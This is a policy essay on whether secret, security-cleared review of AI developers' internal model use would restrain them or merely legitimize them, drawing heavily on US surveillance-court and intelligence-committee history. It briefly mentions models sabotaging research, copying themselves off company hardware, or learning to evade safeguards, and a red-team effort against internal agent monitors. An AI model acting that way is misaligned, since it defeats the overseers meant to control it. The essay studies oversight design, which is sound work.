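# Would Confidential Oversight of Internal AI Deployment Check Developers or Legitimize Them?

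## What is confidential oversight of internal AI use, and why is it disputed?

Companies that build advanced AI models use them internally before anyone else can. Engineers run a new model on the company's own code, let it carry out experiments, and use it to help train its successor. This can go on for weeks or months before a public release, and the company may never release the model.

Confidential oversight of internal AI use means review by a few outsiders who see a developer's protected information and may not publish most of it. The United States has supervised its intelligence agencies this way since the 1970s, through a secret court, congressional committees and inspectors general, and most arguments about doing the same for AI draw on that record. Supporters expect secret reviewers to catch dangerous practices that no journalist or academic could find. Critics expect the reviewers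 to approve nearly everything, and developers to use that approval to deflect questions from everyone else.

### Internal deployment

Internal deployment is a developer's use of an AI model inside its own organisation, whether or not it ever releases the model. Take Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking skills from the US developer Anthropic. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, note that Anthropic had it available internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. Anthropic has also said that staff used it widely in the later stages of its development, and has put their average productivity gain at fourfold, according to Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*

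An engineer might connect such a model to the company's private code and ask it to speed up a piece of training software. The model reads the code, rewrites it and runs the tests. With the right permissions, it can also start a training run. Kwon and Casper (2026) point out in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that a public chatbot can do none of this on the company's servers. The in-house version often has fewer safeguards too. Researchers frequently work with "helpful-only" models, which developers build to comply with any request.

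Definitions of internal deployment differ on whether released models count. Kwon and Casper reserve the term for systems available only within the developing organisation. Charnock and colleagues think this leaves out too much, since a company can sell a model to the public and still use it to write the training code for the next one. They instead count any model that performs "privileged tasks" such as AI research, producing training data, testing other models or maintaining core infrastructure. Under the exclusive definition, a model would fall outside an overseer's remit once it went on sale, even if its in-house work hadn't changed. The task-based definition would probably exclude an unreleased model that studies users' private behaviour to keep them scrolling. The broader sense given above covers both cases.

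### Why outsiders see little, and the reasons for keeping it so

Outsiders learn about a released model because users complain, academics test it, reporters write about it and competitors analyze it. Kwon and Casper observe that internal deployment produces no such signals, so governments cannot reliably find out which systems a company is running, what those systems can do, or whether staff follow the company's announced safety rules. The laws they reviewed help only a little. California's SB 53 requires quarterly summaries of the risks from internal use but provides no independent way to verify them. A proposed federal law, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would let regulators demand code and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), but regulators would first have to know which company to ask.

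There are serious reasons to worry about how developers use AI models internally. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, lists misuse by employees, theft, and models that sabotage research or copy themselves off company hardware. Testing a model just before release comes too late to address these risks if staff have already been using it for months.

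Why not simply publish, then? Developers and policy researchers give several reasons.

One reason for confidentiality is the risk of theft. Internal models may be well ahead of anything on the market, and *Managing Risks from Internal AI Systems*, by Acharya and Delaney, argues that this makes them a prime target for hostile states and others. A detailed public account of how a company guards and uses such a model would help a thief. Confidentiality also protects trade secrets. Charnock and colleagues mention that rivals could learn of a new training run from figures on computing power long before release. Some models also have dangerous capabilities, and a full description of their methods could itself be hazardous. Anthropic held back Mythos Preview because it could quickly find and exploit critical security flaws, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced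 cyber models* (2026). Charnock and colleagues also worry that a misaligned model, meaning one with goals its makers did not intend, might read about the safeguards and learn to evade them.

They also name a reason for secrecy that deserves much less sympathy: disclosing that models work with little human supervision "could attract public or regulatory scrutiny". Outsiders can't tell whether a company is protecting its weights or hiding practices that embarrass it.

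The good reasons for secrecy do not justify hiding everything. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI Framework*, the policy consultant De Mooy (2026) discusses the secret pre-release review that Executive Order 14409 set in motion in June 2026. She accepts that some technical detail should stay classified, but wants the government to disclose that a review took place, how long it lasted and how it ended. Export controls on encryption have worked this way for decades, with public thresholds and classified assessment methods.

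### The intelligence model

Before the mid-1970s, American intelligence agencies operated with very little outside control. The abuses that came to light included COINTELPRO, the FBI's campaign to disrupt domestic political groups, and MKULTRA, the CIA's experiments in mind control. A Senate inquiry known as the Church Committee investigated and proposed permanent intelligence committees in both houses of Congress (Mondale, Stein and Fisher 2016). The Senate set up its committee in 1976 and the House followed a year later. Their members and staff receive classified briefings, hold closed hearings and can respond to what they learn by changing the law or the budget.

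In 1978 Congress passed the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which created the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, or FISC. Donohue (2021) traces the statute to years of hearings and to a Supreme Court ruling that the government could not conduct surveillance for domestic security without independent judicial oversight. The Chief Justice selects FISC's eleven judges from the federal district courts for terms of up to seven years. Ordinarily, a judge decides whether there is probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or its agent. The hearing is ex parte, meaning the judge hears only from the government, which is asking for permission to conduct the surveillance. A separate court of review hears the rare appeals.

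The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (FISC) took on more work after the attacks of September 2001, when Congress asked it to examine whole surveillance programmes as well as individual targets. Under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which covers foreigners abroad, the FISC approved the government's procedures but had no part in choosing targets. Just Security reported that the Section 702 authority lapsed in June 2026.

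The remaining part of the arrangement is the inspectors general, watchdog offices inside government agencies with power to audit and investigate. Congress passed a general statute for them in 1978 and gave the CIA its own statutory inspector general in 1989. In the interview *Has the FISA Court Gone Too Far?* (Waxman and Masters), the law professor Matthew Waxman describes the arrangement as layered. The FISA Court rules on legality, usually in advance. Inspectors general and the congressional committees can review afterwards whether a programme worked and whether the agency kept to its terms. Congress also receives the court's significant opinions, and The Record's *Congressional leaders given access to surveillance court in bid for more transparency* describes a more recent step that lets selected congressional leaders or their proxies attend the court's proceedings.

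### A cleared body for AI, from request to ruling

A cleared body is a court, committee, office or panel whose members hold security clearances or equivalent permission to see secret material. The example below shows how one might oversee internal deployment. It adapts the steps that the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court publishes about its own process, with an AI developer in the government's place, and is not taken from any draft bill.

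Suppose a developer has finished training a model and wants several hundred engineers to use it on research code.

1. The developer files a draft request. The FISC normally wants these seven days ahead. An AI version might set out the tasks the model will perform, who will have access, how long it runs without a human, what share of its changes to training software an expert checks, and how the safeguards have held up under attack. (Charnock and colleagues suggest disclosures along these lines.)
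2. Staff with clearances go through the draft, question the developer, and write an analysis for the member who will decide, including any weaknesses.
3. The member can signal approval, ask for more facts, hold a closed hearing, call in an independent expert, propose conditions or signal a refusal.
4. The developer revises the request, postpones it, withdraws it or presses on.
5. The member rules on the final version. An approval might run for a shorter period than the developer wanted, or carry special reporting duties. A refusal comes with written reasons, which stay secret.

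The surveillance court model fits internal AI deployment imperfectly. Surveillance proceedings are closed partly to avoid tipping off the suspect. Internal deployment has no suspect, so the case for secrecy rests only on concerns about theft, trade secrets and dangerous capabilities. A wiretap order covers a specific target and period, but engineers may retrain an internal model and connect it to new systems every week, so an approval could soon be out of date. FISC judges also belong to a different branch of government from the agencies that appear before them, while an AI panel would need another way to secure its independence from industry.

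The closest existing proposals include only parts of this arrangement. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues for giving private auditors deep and secure access to non-public information because key details "often should remain" confidential. In the summary published by IAPS, the think tank behind the Delaney report, developers would write risk reports on internal use and confidentially send regulators the indicators of insider threat. Other plans take a different approach. According to *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis wants a standards body modelled on FINRA, the industry-funded organisation that regulates American stockbrokers. Just Security's *An Oversight Model for AI in National Security* proposes the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which reviews government counterterrorism programmes, as a model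 for supervising the state's own use of AI, so it does not cover developers.

*Who Can Say No?* (2026) proposes an independent body that would read developers' answers about who holds control over their systems and declare whether those answers are sound. It could not stop a developer from going ahead without a good answer; it could only make it visible that the developer had done so. This is nearly the reverse of the FISC, which can stop the government, though the public seldom sees it do so.

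### Check and legitimation

Oversight checks a developer when it prevents, finds or corrects an abuse or an unsafe practice. An overseer's approval can also legitimize an activity, meaning that people challenge it less because it was approved, whether or not it improved.

Constitutional law has long drawn this distinction. According to Hilado's review, Charles Black's 1960 book on the US Supreme Court, *The People and the Court*, gave courts two prime functions, legitimating the acts of government and checking its other branches. Black thought the legitimating function was more important. Konvitz's *Law of the Land* quotes him saying that the Court's most necessary function "has been that of validation, not that of invalidation". He meant this as praise. People who lose a political fight need some reason to accept the result, and a court that might have struck the law down can give them one.

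So legitimation does harm only when an approval leads people to relax about something the overseer has not really examined or has failed to fix.

A single ruling can both check a programme and give it legitimacy. In November 2020 the FISC's presiding judge, James Boasberg, reviewed the government's procedures for Section 702. *To Oversee or to Overrule* (2021), from the US foreign-policy think tank FPRI, recounts how the press criticised him for once again approving the programme in the face of "widespread violations". Identifying the violations was part of a check, since it put them on record before a judge, and a redacted opinion later made them public. The approval gave legitimacy to the surveillance, which continued under a court order. An AI oversight body could easily have the same two effects if it ordered a developer to log every change a model makes to its training code, and the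 developer then cited that order in a press release.

### The two arguments

The critics' argument runs as follows.

1. A cleared body hears chiefly from the developer that wants permission, and depends on that developer for most of its facts.
2. Outsiders cannot read the evidence or the reasoning, so they cannot tell a careful approval from a careless one.
3. Outsiders do learn that a cleared body approved, if only because the developer tells them. Legislators, journalists and the developer's own staff then press less hard than they otherwise would.
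4. Outside pressure does useful work, because companies often improve their practices once a problem becomes public.
5. Therefore, unless the body corrects at least as much as the lost pressure would have corrected, internal deployment ends up no safer and harder to challenge.

The defenders reply:

1. Outsiders see almost nothing of internal deployment now, so there is little informed pressure for an approval to weaken.
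2. Developers cannot publish the missing facts in full without helping thieves, competitors or attackers.
3. Cleared reviewers can see those facts, and will find faults that outsiders would miss.
4. A developer that expects a review repairs its weak plans or never submits them, so conduct improves even if the body refuses hardly anything.
5. Therefore a cleared body improves on the present arrangement, in which developers largely review themselves.

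Some direct evidence from AI supports the claim that access helps reviewers find faults. Charnock and colleagues report that David Rein, a member of METR's staff, spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. No outsider working from published documents could have done that. But the episode also slightly weakens the case for blanket secrecy, since the public knows that the exercise took place and that it found vulnerabilities.

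The claim that confidential review deters abuse comes from surveillance oversight. Waxman responds to the charge that the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (FISC) is a "rubber stamp" by arguing that officials rarely bring it weak cases, because the Justice Department vets requests first and wants to keep its credibility with the judges. In March 2026, a former chief judge of the court said that its judges frequently push back and make agencies modify their requests (Swift, 2026, *US judge says FISA court not 'rubber stamp' for US intelligence agencies*). Both know the system well, but neither account shows how many abuses the prospect of review prevents. The court approves nearly all requests, which is consistent with both their account and the critics'.

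Much of the disagreement is about what to compare a cleared body with. Even a fairly timid panel looks like progress compared with a developer that answers to nobody, but it could be a step backwards compared with a law that forced developers to publish much more. Kwon and Casper unintentionally help the defenders by arguing that internal deployment removes public accountability "entirely", because an approval cannot displace scrutiny that does not exist. A critic can answer that people who know they are uninformed ask for disclosure laws, and that reassurance from a secret panel might be enough to make them stop.

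### Where the objection comes from

The critics' argument comes mostly from the surveillance debate, where it has a long history and some unlikely supporters. McNeal (2015) complained that the legal reading behind the bulk collection of Americans' phone records was "argued in secret, issued in secret", and that members of Congress did not see it while they were debating whether to renew the statute. From the right, Law & Liberty's *Time to End FISA's "Star Chamber" Court* claims that the security agencies themselves demanded judicial pre-authorisation and have grown steadily more attached to it. If so, it is harder to see the court purely as a restraint on them. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law replies to such critics that COINTELPRO and MKULTRA date from an era when the executive had unfettered discretion.

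Some writing on AI addresses parts of this dispute. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Government Surveillance Reform Act* raises the complaint about one-sided FISC proceedings in discussing AI and the concentration of power, but it criticizes government surveillance. Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* objects that the US government's model testing is not independent of industry influence. The AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* objects to secret development itself, and a cleared body would partly answer that complaint by giving a few more people access.

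De Mooy comes closest to the legitimation objection. She notes that the government cannot compel companies to join its secret review but can reward them by letting them say that their models "successfully completed" it. She presents this as an incentive and does not argue that it would reduce public challenge. She is also writing about review before release, although Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) cites a report that the framework would limit employees' access to a model during the review, which would affect internal deployment too. The claim that secret approval of internal deployment would lead people to challenge it less therefore rests, for now, on an analogy with the surveillance court and on how far that court's approval protected the programmes it reviewed.

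## How can a secret approval shield what it approves?

A secret approval can protect an activity from challenge in five ways. Officials can cite it when critics complain. Overseers who disagree cannot publicly explain why. Overseers who were briefed share the blame if the activity becomes a scandal. Courts can defer to the secret body. And the people under review can satisfy their reviewers with procedures that barely affect the work. There is a case of each in American intelligence history, though some cases are weaker than critics claim. An AI developer could copy some of these methods much more easily than others.

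### Citing the approval

In June 2013 newspapers began publishing documents that Edward Snowden, a contractor, had taken from the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications for the US government. The documents showed that the NSA was collecting records of millions of Americans' phone calls, and that the FISC had been approving this since 2006. The government relied on Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which let it obtain business records "relevant" to a terrorism investigation. The court had accepted that all of a phone company's call records could be relevant.

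Two days after the first story, President Obama (2013), in *Remarks on Health Insurance Reform and an Exchange With Reporters*, began his defence of the programme by citing the people who had approved it. He said that officials had briefed every member of Congress on the phone records, that bipartisan majorities had repeatedly authorised the surveillance since 2006, and that federal judges with lifetime tenure were overseeing the executive. He denied that he was just asking people to trust him, because Congress and the courts were watching too. He called this "a process and a procedure that the American people should feel comfortable about".

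The public could not read the court's reasons, so it had to infer that the programme was sound from its acceptance by judges and legislators. The digital-rights group EFF complained that Obama had ignored the senators calling for transparency and the lawsuits already under way.

He also overstated how much Congress knew. WVTF's *What Did Congress Really Know About NSA Tracking* (2013) reports that Senator Susan Collins, the senior Republican on the Homeland Security Committee in the previous Congress, received a monthly threat briefing but never heard about the phone records. The White House answered that members could have asked to see classified reports. Collins wanted to know how she could ask about a programme she didn't know existed.

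Still, a judge's approval is legitimate evidence in principle. Most people rely on inspectors for bridges and aircraft that they could not assess themselves, and a programme that three branches of government have examined is probably safer than one that nobody has. Obama also explained that the NSA collected phone numbers and call durations without names or content, and said that his own team had examined the programmes and tightened the safeguards. He conceded that other people might weigh privacy differently. The value of the judges' approval depended on how closely they had looked, which his listeners could not find out.

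An AI developer could do the same with one sentence to the press. Suppose reporters learn that a company lets an unreleased model rewrite its successor's training code, and that engineers read only a small fraction of the changes. A spokesperson replies that independent, security-cleared reviewers have examined and approved the arrangement. The reply works only if the rules let the company announce the approval while the reviewers' conditions and doubts stay secret. The government's secret pre-release review, as De Mooy describes it, already comes close to this. Unlike a senator such as Collins, who can contradict a president in public, a reviewer who knew that the company's statement was misleading would have to keep quiet.

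### Objecting without explaining

Senator Jay Rockefeller had this problem ten years earlier. After the attacks of September 2001, President Bush authorised the NSA to listen, without warrants, to international calls of people in the United States whom it suspected of links to al-Qaida. On 17 July 2003, the NSA's director, Michael Hayden, briefed Rockefeller on the programme. Rockefeller had recently become vice chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee. According to Media Matters (2006), he wrote a letter by hand to Vice President Cheney the same day, saying that the activities raised "profound oversight issues". He said he was neither a technician nor a lawyer and the secrecy rules stopped him from consulting one, so he could not evaluate the programme, much less endorse it. According to NBC News' *A glimpse inside the supersecret world of intel*, he added that he was keeping a copy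 in a sealed envelope as a record.

The letter stayed secret until December 2005, when The New York Times exposed the programme. By then Bush had reauthorised it more than three dozen times, according to the Associated Press report *Democrats say briefings on domestic wiretapping weren't approvals* (Shrader, 2005). The White House dismissed the complaints, saying that members "were briefed and informed". Several Democrats who had attended briefings disputed this. Harry Reid, the party's Senate leader, said that officials had left important details out of the one briefing he received. Nancy Pelosi, its House leader, had also sent a letter but could not show it to anyone because it was classified.

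Pat Roberts, the committee's Republican chairman, thought Rockefeller was making excuses. In The Washington Times (2005) he said that a senator has tools for exercising real power over the executive and that "feigning helplessness is not one of those tools". Rockefeller could have raised his worries with Roberts or with the other members who knew. Roberts remembered no objection from him at the many briefings they attended together, and claimed that Rockefeller had voiced support for the programme as recently as two weeks before. If that is right, something other than secrecy kept Rockefeller quiet. Outsiders cannot tell whose account is correct, because the two men were describing closed meetings.

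Rockefeller still saw value in secret oversight. When the White House agreed in May 2006 to brief the full intelligence committees, *Vice Chairman Rockefeller's Statement* (Office of Senator Jay Rockefeller, 2006) welcomed the decision and called careful scrutiny in a classified setting the way to earn public confidence. But the wider briefings did not free him to discuss the programme openly. When the administration put the wiretapping under court approval in January 2007, he told reporters that his views ranged "from skeptical to dubious". He declined to give specifics, the Los Angeles Times (2007) reported, because much of the programme was still classified.

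Senators Ron Wyden and Mark Udall, both on the Intelligence Committee, took a more public approach to the phone records. In May 2011, as Congress was about to extend the Patriot Act, Wyden warned that Americans would be "stunned" and "angry" when they found out how the government was secretly interpreting the law. In the speech, which his office published as *Wyden Says Official Interpretations of Patriot Act Must be Made Public* (2011), he accepted that the government must hide its sources and methods but argued that it should not hide what it thought a statute meant. He and Udall had drafted an amendment that would make the Attorney General publish the official interpretation without describing any particular programme.

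The senators withdrew the amendment the same day. In the Congressional Record's *Senate Colloquy on Secret Law* (2011), the committee's chairwoman, Dianne Feinstein, offers them a committee hearing after the recess and says the committee is the right place for the issue. Wyden also got an assurance that he could bring the amendment back if the hearing didn't satisfy him. Congress then extended the Patriot Act powers for four years, and the interpretation stayed secret until Snowden's disclosures. This is one of the few cases in the public record where a challenge visibly moves from an open forum to a closed one. The senators agreed to the move, and may have expected to lose the vote anyway.

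Their warnings were specific. Udall spoke in 2011 of "unfettered" access to bulk data, such as "a cellphone company's phone records", which was almost exactly what the NSA was collecting. Infowarrior's *There's a Secret Patriot Act, Senator Says* reports that the Justice Department responded by pointing to an official's earlier testimony about hotel, car-rental and driver's licence records. A newspaper reader could not tell who was right. Few of the senators' colleagues could either, because most members of Congress had no staff with clearance to read the interpretation, and anyone who did read it could not discuss it on the floor, as Techdirt's *Senators Reveal That Feds Have Secretly Reinterpreted The PATRIOT Act* (2011) explains. Wyden and Udall repeated their warnings in a letter to the Attorney General in 2012, adding that the operation mattered less to national security than officials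 claimed, according to Common Dreams' *Senators Attack Government's Use of Patriot Act* (2012).

Wyden could have spoken openly in the Senate, though he would probably have lost his committee seat. The Constitution protects members of Congress from prosecution for what they say in Congress, and Senator Mike Gravel used that protection in 1971 to read from the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. A member of an AI panel would have no such protection. The developer could sue a reviewer who broke a confidentiality agreement, and the government could prosecute one who revealed classified material. To put its reviewers in Rockefeller's position, a developer would need terms that cover their opinions as well as its technical facts. Lawyers often draft terms that broad, which could, for instance, treat a dissenting memo as a trade secret because it describes the training process.

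### Sharing the blame

Briefings can also give overseers a reason to stay quiet later. The CIA's interrogation programme, which subjected terrorism suspects to waterboarding and other brutal treatment, began in 2002. Until September 2006, the agency briefed only the chairman and vice chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee about it. According to Feinstein's Senate remarks in the Congressional Record, Hayden, by then the CIA's director, informed the other members only hours before President Bush made the programme public.

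Rockefeller was one of the few members of Congress the CIA briefed. In his statement in the Senate Intelligence Committee's 2014 report, he writes that the briefings gave him "little or no insight" into the programme. The CIA rejected his follow-up questions and at times would not let him consult his lawyer or other members.

The CIA made use of these briefings even though they were thin. The committee's investigators found that Hayden had told foreign ambassadors that every committee member was "fully briefed", and had called the interrogations "America's program". Several senators had already sent him written criticisms. The CIA also misreported senators' views to the Justice Department, whose lawyers cited the supposed absence of objections in a 2007 memo that found the techniques lawful. The briefings also became a public issue in 2009, when Congress argued over whether to investigate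 and much of the argument was about which legislators had attended which meeting. emptywheel's *Rockefeller to Politico* (2009) shows how detailed this argument became. CIA records supported Rockefeller's claim that he had missed a briefing in early 2003, but they also placed his party's senior committee aide in the room. Politicians who are listed as attending have an obvious reason to prefer that nobody looks further.

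The briefings were also inaccurate. The committee spent five and a half years on its review and produced 6,700 classified pages, of which it released a summary of about 500, according to the Congressional Record's *Study of the CIA's Detention and Interrogation Program* (2014). The committee concluded that the interrogations were "far worse" than the CIA had told policymakers and that the agency had avoided or impeded congressional oversight, as listed in Truthout's *20 Key Findings From the Senate Report on CIA Torture*. For instance, the CIA told committee staff that it always gave detainees a chance to cooperate before using the harsh techniques, which was untrue according to Human Rights First's *Senate Report on CIA Torture*.

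The Senate Intelligence Committee's Republican minority rejected much of this. Its rebuttal, which the committee also published, has sections on the timing of the briefings, access to documents and how many members the CIA had informed. MPR News' *Report says CIA misled Senate, White House on interrogation program* (2014) quotes the minority agreeing with John Brennan, who became CIA director in 2013, that the study read like a "prosecutor's brief". Human Rights First notes that both the minority and the CIA nonetheless conceded significant mistakes.

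A better objection is that the implicated committee did eventually investigate, and that Rockefeller, who had known the longest, was among the harshest critics. Fear of blame can lead an overseer to investigate, or at least to keep a sealed copy of a letter. But the committee began its inquiry only after The New York Times reported in December 2007 that the CIA had destroyed videotapes of interrogations, so it needed outside prompting.

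A developer could implicate its reviewers without lying to them. It could brief the panel early, when the plan for an internal model was vague and the risks looked small, and record that nobody objected. If something went wrong a year later, after the model had gained new permissions, the company could truthfully say that the panel had known about the system from the start. The reviewers would then have to either defend the company or admit that they had missed the problem. On a small standing panel that oversees perhaps five companies, most members would eventually face this choice.

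### Leaving it to the secret body

Lawsuits can force an agency to justify itself when no legislator will. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), lawyers, journalists and human rights researchers challenged Section 702 surveillance of foreigners abroad. Their work involved regular calls to people the government was likely to monitor, such as relatives of Guantánamo detainees. One lawyer, Scott McKay, said the government had previously intercepted about 10,000 calls and 20,000 emails involving one of his clients.

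The U.S. Supreme Court ruled against them by five votes to four, on the ground that they lacked standing. A person has standing to sue only if they have suffered an injury or one is imminent, and the plaintiffs could not prove that anyone was intercepting their calls because the list of targets was secret. The majority divided their fear into a chain of separate guesses:

1. The government would target their foreign contacts.
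2. It would use Section 702 to do so, and not some other power.
3. The FISC would approve the surveillance.
4. The interception would succeed.
5. The plaintiffs themselves would be on the line.

The majority considered this chain too speculative to count as an imminent injury.

The plaintiffs warned that in that case nobody could challenge the law in court. The majority answered that its decision "by no means insulates" the law from judicial review, and pointed first to the FISC, which must decide whether the government's procedures comply with the Fourth Amendment. It added that prosecutors must notify defendants when they use evidence from this surveillance, and that phone and internet companies can contest an order before the FISC.

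Critics can fairly cite this as an open court pointing to a secret one to explain why it need not step in. But the majority also said that the absence of any other possible plaintiff is no reason to grant standing, so these plaintiffs would probably have lost even if the FISC had never existed. The FISC's existence did give the majority an answer to an awkward objection.

The reply was weak, especially about notice to defendants. Justice Breyer, dissenting, pointed out that the FISC itself had described its review of this surveillance as "narrowly circumscribed". Prosecutors were not then telling defendants when evidence against them derived from Section 702, and began to do so only in October 2013, eight months after the ruling. The majority had therefore relied on a safeguard that was not working, and the programme's secrecy kept the justices from finding out.

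The American Civil Liberties Union had more success against the phone-records programme. Snowden had leaked a court order addressed to the ACLU's phone provider, so the group could show that the NSA was collecting its records. In May 2015 a federal appeals court in New York ruled that the group therefore had standing and that Section 215 did not authorise the programme, which FISC judges had been approving for nine years. The appeals court also rejected the argument that Congress had ratified the programme by renewing the law, because many members had not known about it.

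An AI developer would have much of this protection even without a cleared body's approval, because people outside the company rarely know that an internal model has put them at risk and would struggle to show an injury. The approval would matter more if something went wrong and a victim sued. The company could then argue that security-cleared experts had judged its precautions reasonable, while the victim's lawyers could not see what those experts had read. A statute that made approval a legal defence would protect developers further, and they would have a strong reason to lobby for one. Even without a statute, regulators might hold back, since an agency with a small staff will tend to focus on areas it thinks nobody else is overseeing.

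### Procedure in place of control

Sociologists have a more general explanation for how an organisation can satisfy its overseers without changing much. John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued in a 1977 article, *Institutionalized Organizations*, that organisations adopt formal structures partly because other people expect them. A company with a safety office looks responsible and attracts support more easily, whatever the office does. When the official procedure would get in the way of the work, managers let practice diverge from it. Meyer and Rowan called this decoupling, and observed that it persists because everyone involved avoids inspecting too closely.

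Lauren Edelman applied the idea to law in *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures* (1992). The US Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned employment discrimination but gave little guidance on how employers could show compliance. Employers created equal-opportunity offices and wrote anti-discrimination policies, which displayed respect for the law and left managers wide discretion. In later research, Edelman and colleagues read around a thousand federal court decisions and found that judges increasingly treated such structures as evidence of fair treatment, often without asking whether they worked. If so, employers had helped to define compliance. Michael Power described a related problem in *The Audit Society* (1997). Auditors seldom have time to examine an organisation's work, so they examine its system for controlling the work. Organisations respond by building systems that are easy to audit.

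Surveillance law may offer an example. Margulies (2021), in *Searching for Accountability Under FISA*, argues that without real commitment from the FBI and the Justice Department the statute "is just a flow chart". He thinks the layers of lawyers and paperwork have sometimes made accountability harder. Senior Justice Department lawyers approved a flawed request to monitor Carter Page, a former Trump campaign adviser, partly because the FBI relied on its reputation for having better information. The FISC depends on the FBI and the Justice Department for its facts, so it cannot make up for their failures on its own.

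Margulies does not think the procedures are empty, though. Before the statute, attorneys general approved most of what FBI director J. Edgar Hoover asked for, including the wiretap on Martin Luther King, and Margulies believes that no director could build such an operation today, in part because of the FISC. Research on employers also supports a more mixed view. Alexandra Kalev, Frank Dobbin and Erin Kelly compared diversity measures at several hundred American workplaces in *Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (2006). Diversity training did little to raise the share of women and black people in management, but making a particular person or committee responsible for results worked noticeably better. A structure adopted for show can evidently still do some good if somebody has to answer for the outcome.

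A developer could pass inspection with an ineffective control while saying almost nothing about it. Suppose the cleared body requires a human expert to approve one in five of the changes that an internal model makes to training code. The company builds a review tool, and its engineers approve exactly the required share. But they are on deadline, so they spend ten seconds on each change and almost never reject one. A panel that inspects the logs would find full compliance. It would discover that the review catches nothing only by sitting with the engineers, or by planting deliberately bad changes and counting how many get through. The company's managers may sincerely believe that the control works.

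### Did approval quiet the public?

Polls taken after Snowden's disclosures give the claim modest support at first. In early June 2013, the Pew Research Center and The Washington Post asked Americans about the NSA's use of secret court orders to track the calls of millions of people, and 56% found it acceptable while 41% did not. In 2006, 51% had found it acceptable to eavesdrop on terrorism suspects without court approval.

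The five-point difference should not be credited to the judges, because the two questions described different programmes and party loyalty moved people far more. Between the two polls, acceptance rose from 37% to 64% among Democrats and fell from 75% to 52% among Republicans. Obama remarked at the time that some people had not worried about surveillance under a Republican president, and the polls suggest that others stopped worrying under a Democratic one.

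Americans were also fairly sceptical of the court. In a July 2013 Pew poll, 56% said the federal courts did not set adequate limits on the government's data collection, and 30% said they did. Half the public still approved of the programme, so many people must have supported it without believing that judges were restraining it. By January 2014 a majority disapproved of it.

Survey experiments can isolate the effect of an approval, but few exist. Pew ran the most relevant one in July 2013. It described the government's data collection differently to different groups of respondents, telling some that it took place "with court approval". Support was about 12 percentage points higher on average among people who heard those words, somewhat more than the effect of mentioning terrorism. But the experiment measured what people told a pollster on one occasion, so it cannot show whether anyone dropped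 a lawsuit or a campaign because a court had approved the collection. Nobody appears to have run an equivalent experiment on secret reviews of AI developers.

Congress's behaviour is more informative. It extended Section 215 in 2010 and again in 2011, the second time by 72 votes to 23 in the Senate, while the NSA was using it to collect phone records in bulk. In July 2013, seven weeks after the first leak, an amendment to stop the collection failed in the House by only 205 votes to 217. In June Obama had asked people to feel comfortable about the programme's process, but by August he was promising to work with Congress on reforming Section 215. The USA Freedom Act of June 2015 ended bulk collection under Section 215 and left the records with the phone companies, allowing the government to search them only with a specific term such as a phone number. It also allowed outside advocates to appear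 before the FISC, and required the government to publish or summarise the court's significant opinions, which is close to what Wyden and Udall had asked for in 2011.

So approval by judges and Congress did not protect the programme for long after the facts came out. Wyden's speech gives older examples of this pattern. President Truman and his advisers secretly approved Project SHAMROCK, under which the NSA and its predecessor read telegrams that Americans sent and received, at times up to 150,000 a month. It lasted about thirty years and ended soon after a Senate committee exposed it in 1975. The warrantless wiretapping stayed hidden for four years, and the court-approved collection of phone records for seven.

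I think legitimation is still a worry even though the public can evidently overrule a secret court once it is informed, because in each case it took a leak, a reporter or a congressional investigation to inform the public. For most of those years, secrecy was the programmes' main protection, and the approvals mattered chiefly to the few people who knew about them. Internal AI deployment would be different because people already know that developers use unreleased models. They would hear about a cleared body's approval at once, while the evidence behind it stayed hidden. The respondents in Pew's experiment were in much the same situation, since they heard that a court had approved the surveillance but not why.

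## What does a near-unanimous approval rate show?

Critics who call the FISC a rubber stamp usually start with how rarely it refuses requests. Clarke (2014), in *Is the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court Really a Rubber Stamp?*, counts 33,900 requests from federal agencies between 1979 and 2012, of which the judges denied eleven. The approval rate, or the share of requests granted with or without changes, was 99.97%. *Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act Court Orders 1979-2022*, a year-by-year table from the privacy group EPIC, lists twelve refusals, including partial ones, and none before 2003.

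The law professor Theodore Ruger wrote in 2007 that the government had no comparable success rate in any other American court. Laura Donohue told the Senate in 2013 that the rate raised a "serious question" about whether the court was doing its intended job. Common Dreams reported in May 2013, a month before the Snowden leaks, that the court had approved all 1,856 of the previous year's applications. According to EPIC's notes, the judges refused none, but they modified 40 and the government withdrew one, so the report was slightly off.

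### From draft to ruling

The scarcity of refusals is less surprising given that the court, like the AI body modelled on it, sees each request first as a draft and only later in final form. After the leaks, the court's presiding judge described the exchanges between these two stages to the Senate (Walton, 2013, *July 29, 2013 letter to Ranking Member Grassley*). One judge is on duty in Washington each week and handles most of the work. A lawyer on the court's staff often phones the Justice Department with questions about a draft. Once the judge has read the draft and the staff analysis, the lawyer tells the department which way the judge is leaning.

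The department can then revise the request, argue against a condition at a hearing, proceed without changes, or drop the request. It files a signed version with the judge for a ruling only if it decides to go ahead.

The 99.97% comes from the Attorney General's annual reports to Congress, which count only final versions of applications. If the government abandoned a draft after a discouraging phone call, it did not appear in the statistics. Even a final application could be left out of the count of refusals. In a 1997 case, a judge accepted that the target was probably a foreign agent but declined to approve the application as written, and the government later moved to withdraw it. EPIC's table, which follows the official reports, lists zero refusals for that year.

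### Why a strict court could still approve nearly everything

Clarke argues that we should expect an approval rate close to 100% from any court that works this way, whether or not it is strict.

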